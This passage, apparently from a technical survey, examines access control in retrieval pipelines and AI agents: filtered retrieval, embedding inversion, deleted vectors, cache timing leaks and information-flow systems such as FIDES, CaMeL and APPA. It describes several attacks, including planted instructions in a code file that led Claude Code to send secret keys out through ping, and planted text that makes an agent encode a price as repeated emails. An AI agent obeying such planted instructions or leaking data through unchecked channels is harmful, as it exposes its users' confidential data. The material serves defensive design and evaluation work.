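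Liu and colleagues cite this result as evidence for row-level security, a feature that attaches an access rule to a database table and applies it to every query. The query that Budigi and Sirigiri print instead checks the tenant and the permitted users in its own WHERE clause. A programmer could leave that clause out of another query, a risk that row-level security removes for accounts subject to the rule. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that row-level security works unchanged with pgvector, the PostgreSQL extension for vector search that Budigi and Sirigiri used. But by default PostgreSQL exempts a table's owner from its rules, so an assistant that connects as the owner gets no protection from them.

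Neither a WHERE clause nor a row-level rule guarantees pre-filtering. PostgreSQL can search a vector index first and then discard the forbidden rows, which is post-filtering inside the database. Budigi and Sirigiri report leakage and speed but not recall, so their single query may have missed permitted documents. With filters for tenant and category, its median time was 0.46 milliseconds, against 1.77 for the split design. Both designs ran on PostgreSQL, and the split design used separate tables in place of separate systems, so the gap may differ with a specialised vector database.

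### How much usefulness filtering costs

A pipeline that returned no documents would satisfy noninterference but be useless. Wutschitz and colleagues tested whether access to a small permitted collection is enough to help a model. They used scientific articles and treated each author as a user who could read only the articles they had written or co-written. The model had to predict the rest of an abstract from its opening words, as a stand-in for helping several authors draft a document.

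The model in every condition was GPT-3, in its *davinci* version. For retrieval, the pipeline used the opening of the abstract to search the bodies of permitted articles and placed the best passages in the prompt. The measure was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. These are the results for the Elsevier collection when the model received the first 10% of the abstract:

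| What the model could use | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No private articles | 10.9 |
| Fine-tuning on all article bodies | 10.6 |
| Retrieval from an unrelated author's articles | 11.2 |
| Retrieval from the authors' other articles | 9.71 |
| Retrieval from all the authors' articles, including the current one | 7.79 |
| Retrieval from the current article only | 7.40 |

The perplexity of 7.79 overstates the benefit, because the retriever could find the body of the article whose abstract the model was predicting. With that article excluded, perplexity rose to 9.71, which preserves a little over a third of the improvement and is closer to what an author would get when starting a new document. The poor result with an unrelated author's articles suggests that the benefit came from relevant text, not just from a longer prompt.

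GPT-3's fine-tuning service did not support training with differential privacy, so Wutschitz and colleagues included the model fine-tuned on every article without it, reasoning that adding privacy protection could not improve the results. This model barely beat the original model on the Elsevier articles and did worse on a second collection, from arXiv, scoring 13.9 against 12.6 (lower is better).

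Wutschitz and colleagues had the resources to test separate models for each group on only 50 abstracts from each collection. With 10% of the abstract as the prompt, the group models scored 8.50 on the Elsevier sample and 10.6 on the arXiv sample. Filtered retrieval from the same documents scored 8.42 on the Elsevier sample and 8.45 on the arXiv sample.

These numbers come from a GPT-3 experiment published in 2023, and both language models and fine-tuning methods have changed since. The experiment also tested text prediction rather than question answering, and authorship is only a rough substitute for an organisation's permissions. Still, the results give some reason to think that filtered retrieval can be at least as useful as training on everything.

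### Following links in a graph

Some pipelines use a knowledge graph as well as a vector index. Software extracts entities such as people, firms and projects from the documents and records the relationships between them as links. A vector search finds a starting chunk, and the pipeline follows links from that chunk's entities to collect related facts.

Following graph links after a filtered search can bypass the filter. Suppose that D1, the project description, names the contractor, and D4 contains the contractor's quotation. The graph links the project to the contractor and the contractor to the price of £450,000. When Bob asks who is doing the building work, the filtered vector search correctly returns D1. The pipeline then follows the links to the contractor and the price, which comes from D4, a document Bob is not allowed to read. This can happen without an attacker planting anything,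 because both documents already mention the same firm.

Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, calls this retrieval pivot risk and finds that it causes leaks that vector search alone would not. The paper also defines a measure of how much the graph amplifies leakage compared with a vector-only system. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe the defence as checking authorisation at every hop. In the example, the check would let Bob go from the project to the contractor but not on to the price. Such checks need accurate labels on the graph too, and Liu and colleagues report that defences of this kind remain vulnerable when 5% to 10% of document labels are wrong.

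Labelling a graph is harder than labelling chunks, because several documents can support the same link. If D1 and D4 each state that the contractor is working on the project, Bob may follow that link, since he could learn it from D1 alone. In general, a group may use a link if there is a single document that establishes it and that every member may read. But if a model writes a description of the contractor from D1 and D4 together, the description needs the intersection of their labels, {Alice, Carol}, so Bob may not read it. The same applies to summaries of whole clusters of entities, which some graph pipelines prepare in advance. A summary drawn from hundreds of documents may have a label that lets almost nobody read it.

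The pipeline also has to check permissions at each hop before it selects or ranks links. If it selects the ten strongest links and then removes the forbidden ones, forbidden links can crowd out permitted ones, as D3 and D4 crowded out D1. If it measures an entity's importance by counting all its links, the forbidden ones affect the ranking. Noninterference requires the pipeline to behave as if it had built the graph from D_U alone.

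These precautions matter because graphs expose a different kind of information. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, by Liu, Zhang and Wang, reports extraction attacks showing that graph-based systems may leak less of the original text but are much more vulnerable to the extraction of entities and relationships. A document's owner may have wanted to hide only a single relationship, such as the one between a contractor and a price.

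Giving each tenant a separate graph removes the need to check every hop for a tenant boundary. *post-graph-rag* (2026) describes a PostgreSQL system that keeps each tenant's entities in a separate part of the database. The contractor in one tenant's graph is then a different entity from a contractor of the same name in another's, and no link connects them. The operator can also delete a tenant in one command by dropping that part of the database. Separate tenant graphs suit customers who share no documents. Alice, Bob and Carol have overlapping permissions within one firm, so they would still need either checks inside the graph or a separate graph for each set of documents that someone may read.

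## Protected data outside the retrieval filter

The proof for filtered retrieval covers only attackers who log in under their own identity and ask questions, not those who copy the index file, restore a backup or read the logs. It also fails if the pipeline reuses data that never passed the filter. In *SoK*, Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) reviewed 72 papers on privacy in retrieval pipelines and found that leaks can start at many points, and that few papers state which kind of leak they protect against.

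To protect stored files too, an operator has to extend the no-bypass premise to every route from the store to a person.

### Recovering text from vectors

An attacker can often turn a stored vector back into text. The best-known tool, Vec2Text, starts with a guess, embeds it, compares the result with the stolen vector and uses a trained model to correct the guess. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption* (Ye, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Vec2Text's reconstructions from unprotected vectors of MS MARCO, a collection of web-search passages, scored 83 out of 100 on BLEU, which compares short runs of words with the original. The vector for D4, the contractor's quotation, therefore needs the same reader label as D4 itself.

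Recovery depends heavily on the kind of text. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) applied a ready-made Vec2Text model to several collections without retraining it.

| Records | What the attack recovered |
|---|---|
| 98 Wikipedia biographies of living people | 25.5% of personal names, 46.4% of places |
| 1,000 synthetic clinical records | 49.9% of surnames, 28.0% of diagnoses, no dates of birth |
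| 1,000 synthetic patient histories (Synthea) | 100% of age and gender markers |
| 100 real intensive-care notes (MIMIC-III) | Almost nothing |

The surnames were not lucky guesses: when the researchers gave the model 200 vectors of random noise, it never produced a correct one.

The result for the intensive-care notes reflects a weak attack. The ready-made model scored 0.009 on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words two texts share on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored 0.232 after the researchers retrained it on medical text and changed how it searched for wording. The second score covers only the records they kept for the comparison, so it may overstate recovery across all the notes. Liu and colleagues cite this case to argue that a near-zero score means little unless the attack works on the unprotected system.

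ROUGE-L also has a baseline above zero. When Chakraborttii and colleagues added so much noise that the vectors no longer resembled the originals, the attack still scored 0.073, because the model writes fluent sentences that share common words with any text. The score of 0.207 on ordinary Wikipedia articles therefore shows real recovery, but less than a comparison with zero would suggest.

Ye and colleagues propose to encrypt the vectors in a way that still permits searching. Their scheme multiplies each vector e by a secret number s and adds random noise λ:

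e′ = s·e + λ, with ‖λ‖ < 3sβ/8.

The paper proves that if one document is closer to the question than another by more than β, the encrypted vectors keep that order. It does not prove that the text cannot be recovered. The evidence for that is experimental: the BLEU score of the recovered text falls from 83.0 to 12.4. The paper describes no attack adapted to the encryption, but one is easy to imagine. With the paper's settings of s = 3 and β = 0.2, dividing the encrypted vector e′ by s leaves the original vector plus noise of length below 0.075. If the original vectors have length one, as is common, an attacker could estimate s from the average length of the stored vectors. An inversion model trained on slightly noisy vectors might then score well above 12.4.

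### Vectors left after deletion

The recovery rates in the table above are all for records that the database had supposedly deleted. Chakraborttii and colleagues put 5,000 Wikipedia records into each of three systems that use HNSW indexes, and deleted 500. ChromaDB then returned nothing for the deleted records, but its index file still contained all 500 vectors. The HNSW index they used in FAISS has no working delete function. The evidence for Weaviate is indirect because its storage format prevented extraction, but its files grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion.

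Images have the same problem. A simple classifier trained on the remaining photographs matched 99.17% of deleted face vectors to the right person among 158.

Deleted vectors also affect live searches, because an HNSW search still passes through them to reach others. Chakraborttii and colleagues compared an index that hid 50 deleted vectors with one that no longer contained them, and 95% of the result lists differed. They placed their test queries very close to the deleted vectors, so results for ordinary queries would probably change less often. But the retriever still has an input outside D_U, the documents the audience may read, so step 2 of the proof fails. Rebuilding the index from the remaining documents makes step 2 hold again.

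Truly removing the vectors also reduced search time from 34.8 to 33.3 microseconds. In principle, someone could use the difference to tell whether a deletion was real, but 1.5 microseconds would be hard to detect through a network and a language model that takes seconds to answer.

Rebuilding does not remove copies of the old file. Chakraborttii and colleagues suggest encrypting the deleted vectors and destroying the key, which took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors and reduced recovery to zero. Encryption leaves the deleted points in the graph, so the index still needs repair. The method also depends on really destroying the key, and an ordinary deletion in SQLite, a common small database, leaves the key readable on disk. Because the vectors are encrypted only when they are deleted, earlier backups would still contain readable copies. The operator has to let old backups expire or encrypt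 backups from the start with keys stored elsewhere.

### Encrypted stores

*Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhou, Feng and Yang, 2025) describes SAG, a system that encrypts both the text and the vectors before storage. When Alice asks a question, SAG checks her identity, decrypts her private documents and adds the public ones. It then searches the combined collection in the usual way and puts the selected text into the prompt unencrypted.

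Their confidentiality proof uses a standard game in which an attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one, and must identify which one was encrypted. If the underlying cipher is secure, the attacker can do only negligibly better than guessing. The proof assumes that the attacker sees only stored data and that trusted hardware protects the keys, so it covers a stolen disk but not what the model writes after decryption. If Alice sends Bob an answer based on D4, the encryption does not keep the D4 content in that answer from him. Liu and colleagues point out that encrypting a store does not stop a model from quoting retrieved passages.

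SAG separates its users by searching only the asker's private documents and the public ones. This pre-filtering would work equally well on an unencrypted store.

One version of SAG derives each chunk's key from the previous chunk's key. Someone who steals a key can't use it to decrypt earlier chunks, but can decrypt every later one, because each encrypted chunk contains the next key.

SAG has to decrypt documents before searching them. *PRAG* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers. The server can't read the vectors, but it can see which points in the index graph each search visits. In a simulation with 100,000 encrypted samples and 10,000 queries, an attacker used these paths to recover 34.7% of the graph's links. The links reveal which documents resemble each other, but not their contents.

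Li and colleagues add dummy searches to hide the real ones, and periodically re-encrypt and regroup the data so that observations can't accumulate. With both defences, recovery fell to 1.1%, searches took 28% longer and recall slipped from 72.45% to 71.92%. They also prove that, apart from a negligible term, the attacker's advantage in reconstructing the graph is at most

Q / ((1 + ρ)|D|),

where Q is the number of queries between re-encryptions, ρ is the rate of dummy accesses and |D| is the number of stored vectors. For the strongest setting they tested, this is 1,000 / (1.3 × 100,000), or 0.77%. The simulated attack recovered more than that, so the bound may apply to something other than the share of links recovered.

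These theorems are about protecting the documents and questions from the cloud server, and they assume the client is trusted. If Alice, Bob and Carol share one client, that client still needs a permission filter.

*MESS* (2026) proves a bound on what a search path reveals about the question. The index receives randomly altered codes in place of the question's vector. Since the index is fixed and the search uses only these codes, the path can't reveal more about the question than the codes do. The bound is a form of differential privacy that weakens as the two questions being compared become less alike. Repeated questions need a separate bound, because a server may notice the repetition even if it can't tell what the person asked. Neither bound limits what the server learns about the documents.

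### A secret transformation for each policy

The schemes that transform embeddings differently for each access policy come with a different kind of proof. One of them appends to every vector a block of numbers, called an anchor, that is the same for all documents under a policy. The anchors of different policies are perpendicular to each other, and a factor M sets their size. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* derives how large M must be to keep policies apart. For vectors of length one and without added noise:

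- If the question and document have the same policy, their similarity before rescaling is at least M² − 1.
- If they have different policies, it is at most 1.

Every permitted document therefore ranks above every forbidden one if M² > 2. In tests on 3,600 medical documents under nine policies, ordinary search returned at least one forbidden chunk for every query, while the transformed stores returned no forbidden chunks.

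This result concerns only ranking. In the same study, the transformation didn't hide the vectors, prevent outsiders from constructing valid queries, or stop an observer from telling which policy a document belongs to. The researchers gave an attacker pairs of original and transformed vectors and fitted a linear map from one to the other. The table shows how many pairs the attacker needed with three embedding models.

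| Scheme | Pairs needed to recover embeddings | Pairs needed to forge queries |
|---|---|---|
| Trans-RAG (secret rotation, noise and a nonlinear step) | 300–400 | 500–1,800 |
| Anchors with a shared rotation | 200–300 | 200–300 |
| Distance-comparison-preserving encryption | 300–400 | 500–1,200 |

An attack counted as successful if it reproduced at least 80% of the correct top ten search results, so the numbers do not measure recovered text. The same procedure needed 300 pairs on unprotected vectors, which suggests that the transformations made recovery almost no harder.

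These tests assume a strong attacker. A user must collude with the cloud provider to obtain pairs for someone else's policy, and must be able to send vectors directly to the database to use a forged query. But the provider can sort documents by policy without any pairs. An automatic clustering method did this perfectly or almost perfectly for all three schemes, so a provider could learn how many documents each policy covers.

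A separate test by Chakraborttii and colleagues shows that the protection depends on keeping the transformation secret. Vec2Text scored 0.073 on randomly rotated vectors, the same as on pure noise, and 0.215 after the researchers reversed the rotation. They argue that someone who can read the stored vectors may also find the rotation in the server's configuration files.

*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* suggests that a trusted server should authenticate transformed queries and change the keys periodically, but tests neither measure. Authentication would block forged queries but would not protect the stored vectors from anyone who can read them.

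### Caches, memory and logs

Caches can make a pipeline violate noninterference even if nobody steals a file. An answer cache saves the model's replies and reuses one when someone asks a similar question. If Alice asks whether the project can afford the contractor and Bob asks the same thing an hour later, a shared cache gives him Alice's answer, which was based on D2 and D4. The filter never runs for Bob's question, and the cache violates the premise that the pipeline has no other shared state.

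One fix is to save each answer with the combined label of its context and give it only to people listed in that label. This stops Bob from seeing the answer about the contractor, but a subtler leak remains. Suppose the pipeline retrieves two chunks, and Alice asks whether anyone has discussed cancelling the project.

| | Store with all four documents | Store without D3 and D4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's context | D3, D4 | D2, D1 |
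| Label of the saved answer | {Alice} | {Alice, Bob} |
| Bob asks the same question | Waits for a new answer | Gets the saved answer at once |

Bob can use the delay to learn something about documents he can't read. Giving each user a separate cache prevents this, because everything in Bob's cache then comes from documents he was allowed to read. The pipeline must also discard saved answers when the documents or permissions change.

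A prompt cache on the model's server stores intermediate calculations for the beginning of a prompt, so the server can more quickly process later prompts that begin with exactly the same text. Even if the cache doesn't change the answers, the time saved can reveal that someone recently sent the same text. Suppose the pipeline puts retrieved chunks directly after the operator's instructions, and Alice's last context began with D3. Bob uploads a document containing his guess at the opening of D3, then asks a question that retrieves it. If the first word of the reply arrives unusually quickly, his guess may be right. Because the match must be exact, this attack threatens standard forms with one unknown field more than free prose.

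If the policy counts response time as part of the output, a shared prompt cache breaks the same premise as a shared answer cache. The operator can restore that premise by sharing only the calculations for the fixed instructions and keeping everything after them separate for each user. The server then repeats some work when two users retrieve the same documents.

Conversation memory can bypass the filter even when it belongs to only one person. In a private chat with Alice, the assistant might note that she is considering cancelling the project. If it later loads this note in a chat she shares with Bob, her private information enters the context for answers that Bob will see. The pipeline therefore has to label every memory as it would a saved answer and filter it before each use.

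People who don't use the assistant can often read its logs. If a log records full prompts, an engineer who can search it could read Alice's notes. The proof doesn't cover this, because it compares only what the assistant's users see. Operators can log document identifiers instead of text, or restrict each entry to people allowed to read everything in its context. If the firm later fine-tunes its model on logged conversations, the model's parameters will depend on private documents, and the clean-model premise will fail for every user.

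### Permissions in the model's weights

A firm may still want a model to learn from its private documents. The firm can keep an exact guarantee by leaving the base model unchanged and training a separate adapter, a small set of extra parameters, for each reader label. It then loads only the adapters whose labels include everyone who will see the answer.

For Bob, the pipeline would load one adapter trained on D1 and another trained on D2. Neither training run uses D3 or D4, so changing those documents can't change the parameters behind Bob's answers. The clean-model premise can therefore be relaxed to let the parameters depend on private documents, provided that those documents are all in D_U, and the guarantee holds regardless of how the model behaves.

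The same boundaries must apply to the rest of the training process. If the firm chooses training settings using all its documents, or trains a router on all of them to select adapters, the hidden documents become an input again. Removing a document also requires retraining its adapter. Liu and colleagues note that an attacker may try to recover text from adapter weights, so the weights need the same protection as the documents.

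In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classify three earlier systems (Permissioned LLMs, AC-LoRA and AdapterSwap) as methods that use an adapter for each domain. They argue that such fixed divisions scale poorly as roles and permission levels multiply. Whether any of these systems satisfies noninterference depends on how it trains, selects and combines its adapters.

Other methods train a model to withhold information from people who lack permission. Sun and colleagues put SudoLM in this group. If one set of parameters is trained on everyone's documents, changing D3 can change the parameters that produce Bob's answers. Tests can measure how often the model withholds D3, but its design no longer rules out a leak.

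PERMIT itself leaves restricted text in the prompt and changes the model's internal calculations. At a chosen layer, the model represents each piece of text it processes as a hidden state h, a list of several thousand numbers. PERMIT replaces it with

h + αRᵀ(ψ(Rh) − Rh).

Here R picks out a small set of directions that vary with permissions, ψ is a learned adjustment for the user's permission level, and α sets its strength. Sun and colleagues chose this design because, in one model, 13 of 3,584 dimensions accounted for 80% of the variation between permission levels.

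PERMIT was tested on hospital records in which each permission level allows access to certain fields. The table shows the share of answers that disclosed restricted information.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No permission rules | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| Rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 42.2% |
| PERMIT, offset version | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| PERMIT, gated version | 0.1% | 11.0% |

The offset version shifts and recombines the selected directions, while the gated version only weakens them. When Sun and colleagues added prompt injections, such as a claim to have administrator privileges, the offset version's leakage on Llama rose from zero to 1.0%. They do not claim a formal guarantee. They warn that attackers who adapt to the method may be more successful, and recommend using it alongside ordinary access control.

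Even Llama's result of zero disclosed facts would not establish noninterference, because a restricted diagnosis could still influence which permitted details the model mentions. In these records, ordinary code could remove forbidden fields before building the prompt, so that the proof for filtered retrieval would apply again. PERMIT is more useful where permitted and restricted information share a sentence and no program can reliably separate them, but its protection there is only as good as the measured leakage rate.

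## Labelling generated text and checking where it goes

Suppose the assistant tells Alice that the project can't afford the contractor, and offers to email Bob a summary. The permission filter has worked correctly, because Alice is allowed to read both the budget (D2) and the quotation (D4). But Bob is not allowed to read D4, and the summary would reveal something about it.

If Alice had named Bob at the start, the pipeline could have searched only the documents that both of them may read, D1 and D2, and the model would have had nothing to leak. But Bob came up only after the model had read D4. Relying on the model to notice the problem is risky, because the Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) found this kind of judgement unreliable even when nobody is attacking. They gave three AI agents 12 realistic tasks that tested, among other things, whether an agent considers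 who will see its output. No agent was both fully correct and fully safe on all 12.

### A label computed from the context

Conservative labelling decides who may read a generated text without examining the text. If the context consists of pieces c₁, …, cₙ, the output y gets the label

ℓ(y) = ℓ(c₁) ∩ … ∩ ℓ(cₙ).

The summary, like the answer it is based on, gets the label {Alice}.

The rule is sound for any model. If Bob is on the output's label, he may read every piece of the context, so changing a document he may not read does not change the context. As in the proof for filtered retrieval, every possible output then keeps the same probability, provided that the model's training data included no protected documents. If Bob is not on the label, the system withholds the text from him. The model may translate D4, paraphrase it or reduce it to "too expensive", but the label stays the same because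 software computes it from the inputs.

This argument applies only once the context is fixed. The retriever chose those pieces from everything Alice may read, including D3, her notes on cancelling the project. That choice can reveal information, as it did with the shared answer cache. To cover it, the system would have to intersect the labels of all the documents the retriever searched. For Alice the result is always {Alice}, so she could never share an answer with anyone.

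Even without that extra caution, labels tend to become too strict, a problem called label creep. If Alice's first question retrieves her notes, D3, they stay in the conversation history and so in the context for later questions. When the assistant later describes the building using only D1, which everyone may read, the description still gets the label {Alice}. If each document were open to a random half of a firm's 1,000 staff, an answer based on ten documents would have about one permitted reader on average. Real permissions overlap more than random ones, so the set of permitted readers shrinks more slowly in practice.

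A finer rule would require knowing which documents influenced the answer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes this as an open research problem, because a language model mixes all its inputs.

### Emailing Bob under FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that combines conservative labelling with a check on every tool call. Its central component is a planner, a program that passes the conversation to a language model. The model either answers or requests a tool call, such as a search or an email. The planner runs any requested tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again.

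FIDES labels each message, tool result and tool-call argument. Before running a tool that sends an argument a to a set of people R, the planner checks that R ⊆ ℓ(a), meaning that every recipient is allowed to read a. Ordinary code makes this comparison, so the model can't override it by generating text.

When Alice accepts the offer to email Bob, an assistant built on FIDES would proceed as follows.

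1. Alice's request enters the conversation. FIDES by default treats what a user types as public.
2. The search tool returns D2 and D4. Their labels are stricter than the conversation's, so the planner stores the texts in variables and shows the model only two names, say #1 and #2. The conversation's label doesn't change.
3. The model asks an isolated second model to summarise #1 and #2. The isolated model reads the texts but has no tools. The planner stores its summary as #3, with the combined label {Alice}.
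4. The main model requests an email to Bob containing #3. The planner looks up the label, finds that Bob is not on it and blocks the call.

The text kept its label after passing through a second model. A simpler planner that put D2 and D4 into the conversation would also have blocked this email. But the whole conversation would have had the label {Alice}, so the assistant could not have written to Bob about anything else. With variables, it can still send him D2, or a summary of D2 alone. If the main model needs to see a value to decide what to do next, it can open the variable, and the conversation then takes on that variable's label.

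The check prevents leaks only through the channels that the policy covers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which asked for approval before running many shell commands that could send data out, but not before running *ping*. Instructions hidden in a code file made the agent read secret keys and *ping* an address that contained them. Looking up the address sent the keys to the attacker's server.

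### What the choice of action reveals

FIDES does not provide noninterference for confidential data, because it allows implicit flows. Suppose Alice tells the assistant to send Bob the budget if the quotation exceeds it, and otherwise to do nothing. The model opens #1 and #2 to compare the figures, then requests an email to Bob containing #1. The planner checks the label of that text, {Alice, Bob}, and sends it. Bob has received only a document he may read, but if he knows what Alice asked for, he can work out whether the quotation is above £400,000 from whether the email arrives.

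Costa and colleagues aim for a weaker property, explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of all the data that tools can read or write, and write d₁ ≈ d₂ if everything an observer may see is the same in both. A run that starts from d₁ takes a particular path, the series of tool calls it makes. Let g be the function that gives the effect of following that path from any starting data. Explicit secrecy requires that, for every d₁, every path a run can take from it and every d₂,

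d₁ ≈ d₂ ⇒ g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂).

Unlike noninterference, explicit secrecy requires the second version of the data to be run along the path chosen under the first. In the example, that path ends with sending #1 to Bob. If D4 had contained a quotation of £300,000, following the path would still have sent him the same budget, so the example satisfies explicit secrecy. Under noninterference, the second run would follow its own path, and Bob would get no email.

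The definition in the paper's first version, from May 2025, is weaker than its name suggests because it treats text the model has already written into a tool call as a fixed part of the path. Under a literal reading, an assistant could read the price in D4, email it to Bob and still satisfy the formula, because repeating the path with a different D4 would send the same price. The planner's label check would block that email, so here FIDES protects more than the formula requires. The formal model also assumes that the language model is deterministic, and it excludes timing and the size of network messages.

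Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy because they considered noninterference too restrictive. Under noninterference, once the assistant had called a tool that might read restricted data, it could in effect no longer call any tool whose effects outsiders can see. They point out that TaintDroid, a system for tracking private data on Android phones, made the same compromise.

How much leaks through the choice of action depends on who controls that choice. Alice's instruction revealed one fact, but if Bob could plant an instruction in a shared document, he could have the assistant email him D2 once for every £10,000 in the quotation. Each email would pass the check on readers, and Bob could count all 45 to work out the amount.

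FIDES addresses this with a second label that marks data as trusted or untrusted. A result is untrusted if any of its sources is, and a policy can block consequential tool calls that depend on untrusted data. If the firm labels shared documents as untrusted, Bob's instruction can't trigger the emails under such a policy.

A September 2025 revision of the paper claims noninterference for integrity while keeping explicit secrecy for confidentiality. This difference is reasonable because Alice usually wants confidential documents to affect what the assistant does, but rarely wants a stranger's text to determine its actions. The planner can keep such text in variables while the main model works from her request, so changing the text doesn't change which tools the main model calls. Some tasks require acting on untrusted content, such as replying only if an email contains a meeting request. For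 these, FIDES can let the isolated model return a yes or no, which gives the untrusted text limited influence.

### How many tasks survive the checks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks with attacks planted in the data the agent reads. The table gives the May 2025 results for GPT-4o. Task completion was measured in runs without attacks, and the last column shows the number of successful attacks, excluding cases the researchers thought AgentDojo had scored wrongly.

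| Planner | Policy checks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Off | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary | On | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% | 0 |
| FIDES | Off | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% | 21 |
| FIDES | On | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% | 0 |

With the checks on, FIDES completed about eight percentage points more tasks than the ordinary planner. The paper calls the overall loss of usefulness modest, but for a firm considering the system with GPT-4o, the relevant drop is from 84% to 50%.

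Some of that loss came from the model, which confused variable names or opened untrusted data it didn't need. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES led the ordinary planner by 16 points when both had checks and trailed it by only 6.3 points when neither did. Other failures were expected, because many banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy is meant to prevent.

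The zeros in the last column mean that no attack broke the chosen policies, but some planted instructions still altered the wording of a message. The researchers had to create the labels themselves. They marked as untrusted every field that any attack in the benchmark uses, but a firm can't know in advance which fields an attacker will choose.

These results are only indirect evidence about confidentiality. The attacks were all prompt injections, and in these tests FIDES put a result in a variable only if the result was untrusted, never because its readers were restricted. The benchmark is also dated. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) left it out of their tests in *APPA* because frontier models now resist its attacks without any defence.

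### From reader sets to three levels

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version of FIDES in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Labels in the FIDES paper can list individual readers, but this release has three fixed levels of confidentiality: public, private and user identity.

Three levels can't express the policy in the example, because D2 and D4 would both be private. If the firm limits the email tool to public text, the assistant can't send Bob the budget, which he is allowed to read. If the firm lets the tool send private text, the assistant can also send him the quotation. The levels suit a simpler rule, such as keeping the contents of a private code repository out of public comments, the kind of case Microsoft uses to explain the release.

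The defaults don't suit a confidential document store. The release automatically hides untrusted results in variables, but a confidential document from a trusted source goes straight into the main model's context and restricts the rest of the run. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats its results as trusted and public, so an unlabelled search tool would let the assistant send D4 to anyone. Microsoft lists this among the release's limitations and asks developers whether unlabelled data should count as untrusted instead.

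Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes prototypes that still use reader lists, and the label of an agent's email is again the intersection of its sources' labels. The article's sample policy for posting to a Teams channel allows every message written in a trusted context and compares readers only when the context is untrusted. The reasoning is that if no outsider could have manipulated the model, the user presumably meant to share the text.

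Under that policy, an assistant that had read only the firm's own documents, all labelled trusted, could post the contractor summary to a channel that includes Bob. The policy would stop an attacker from causing the leak, but it wouldn't stop the model from causing it by mistake. A firm that wants protection from both has to compare readers in every context, including trusted ones.

### Writing the program first

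*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that sets more of the plan before it reads any documents. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For Alice's request, the program would fetch the budget and the quotation, ask an isolated model to compare them, and email the result to Bob.

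An interpreter then runs the program. It records where each value came from and who may read it, and combines these records when the program computes a new value. When the program reaches the email call, the interpreter finds that the summary depends on D4 and stops the call. The isolated model can turn a document into a value but can't call tools, and the model that wrote the program never sees the document. Text planted in D4 could therefore corrupt the summary but could not add a second email to the program.

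Writing the plan as code also exposes some implicit flows. If the program contains "if the quotation exceeds the budget, email Bob", the interpreter can detect that sending the email depends on D4 even if the email's text doesn't. CaMeL has a strict mode that tracks such dependencies, although later work found flaws in its tracking.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, against 84% for a system without the defence. They used different models from Costa and colleagues, so these figures don't show that CaMeL is more useful than FIDES. CaMeL has trouble with requests such as "do what the email from Carol asks", because the planning model has to write the program before the email is read.

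### When the monitor blocks a call

A system that only blocks calls can leave an agent stuck. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that reading more documents never helps an agent whose label is too strict for the intended recipients, because each new document can only leave the label as it is or shrink it. Their system, APPA, looks for another permitted way forward and reports it to the model. For the email to Bob, there are three kinds of remedy to consider:

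- **Approval of one call.** A person, a fixed rule or another model approves this exact email, within limits that the operator has set in advance. The approval changes no labels and doesn't carry over to the next email.
- **An approved transformation.** A registered program rewrites the text and gives the result a new label. The program becomes part of the trusted base. Deleting the price would not be enough here, since the words "too expensive" also depend on D4.
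- **A separate branch.** The agent reads D4 in a temporary copy of the conversation, and the original keeps its label. The branch can't be used to get the summary to Bob, because a result returned from it normally keeps its own label, but it lets the assistant write to him about other matters.

APPA also catches a leak that a simpler check would miss. One tool in its tests reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single step. The conversation's label is not yet confidential when the tool is called, so a monitor that checked only that label would let the tool run. Before the call, APPA combines the conversation's label with the label the tool is declared to contribute, and checks the combination. When the tool returns, APPA checks the actual result before the model receives it.

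When a tool has no label, APPA marks its output as unknown and lets the agent work with it. If the agent later tries to send something derived from that output, the monitor runs a registered procedure to determine the label. If no such procedure exists or it fails, the monitor blocks the call. A firm can therefore start using APPA before it has labelled every tool, and the missing labels cause delays rather than leaks, provided that the procedures assign labels correctly.

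Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on AgentThreatBench, an existing set of attacks, and on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office scenarios they wrote. They used GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. With APPA, no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs, and the models completed 64% to 77% of AgentThreatBench tasks and 87% to 91% of Bench-Corp tasks, depending on the model and the prompt.

Kravchenko and colleagues also ran two configurations that they wrote themselves, based on the FIDES features in Agent Framework. On Bench-Corp, these completed only 36% to 46% of tasks, and between 26% and 35% of attacks succeeded. But their policies left out several rules that Bench-Corp tests, such as those that allow only exact recipients or restrict the order of steps. The gap therefore reflects differences in the policies as well as in how well each system enforced them.

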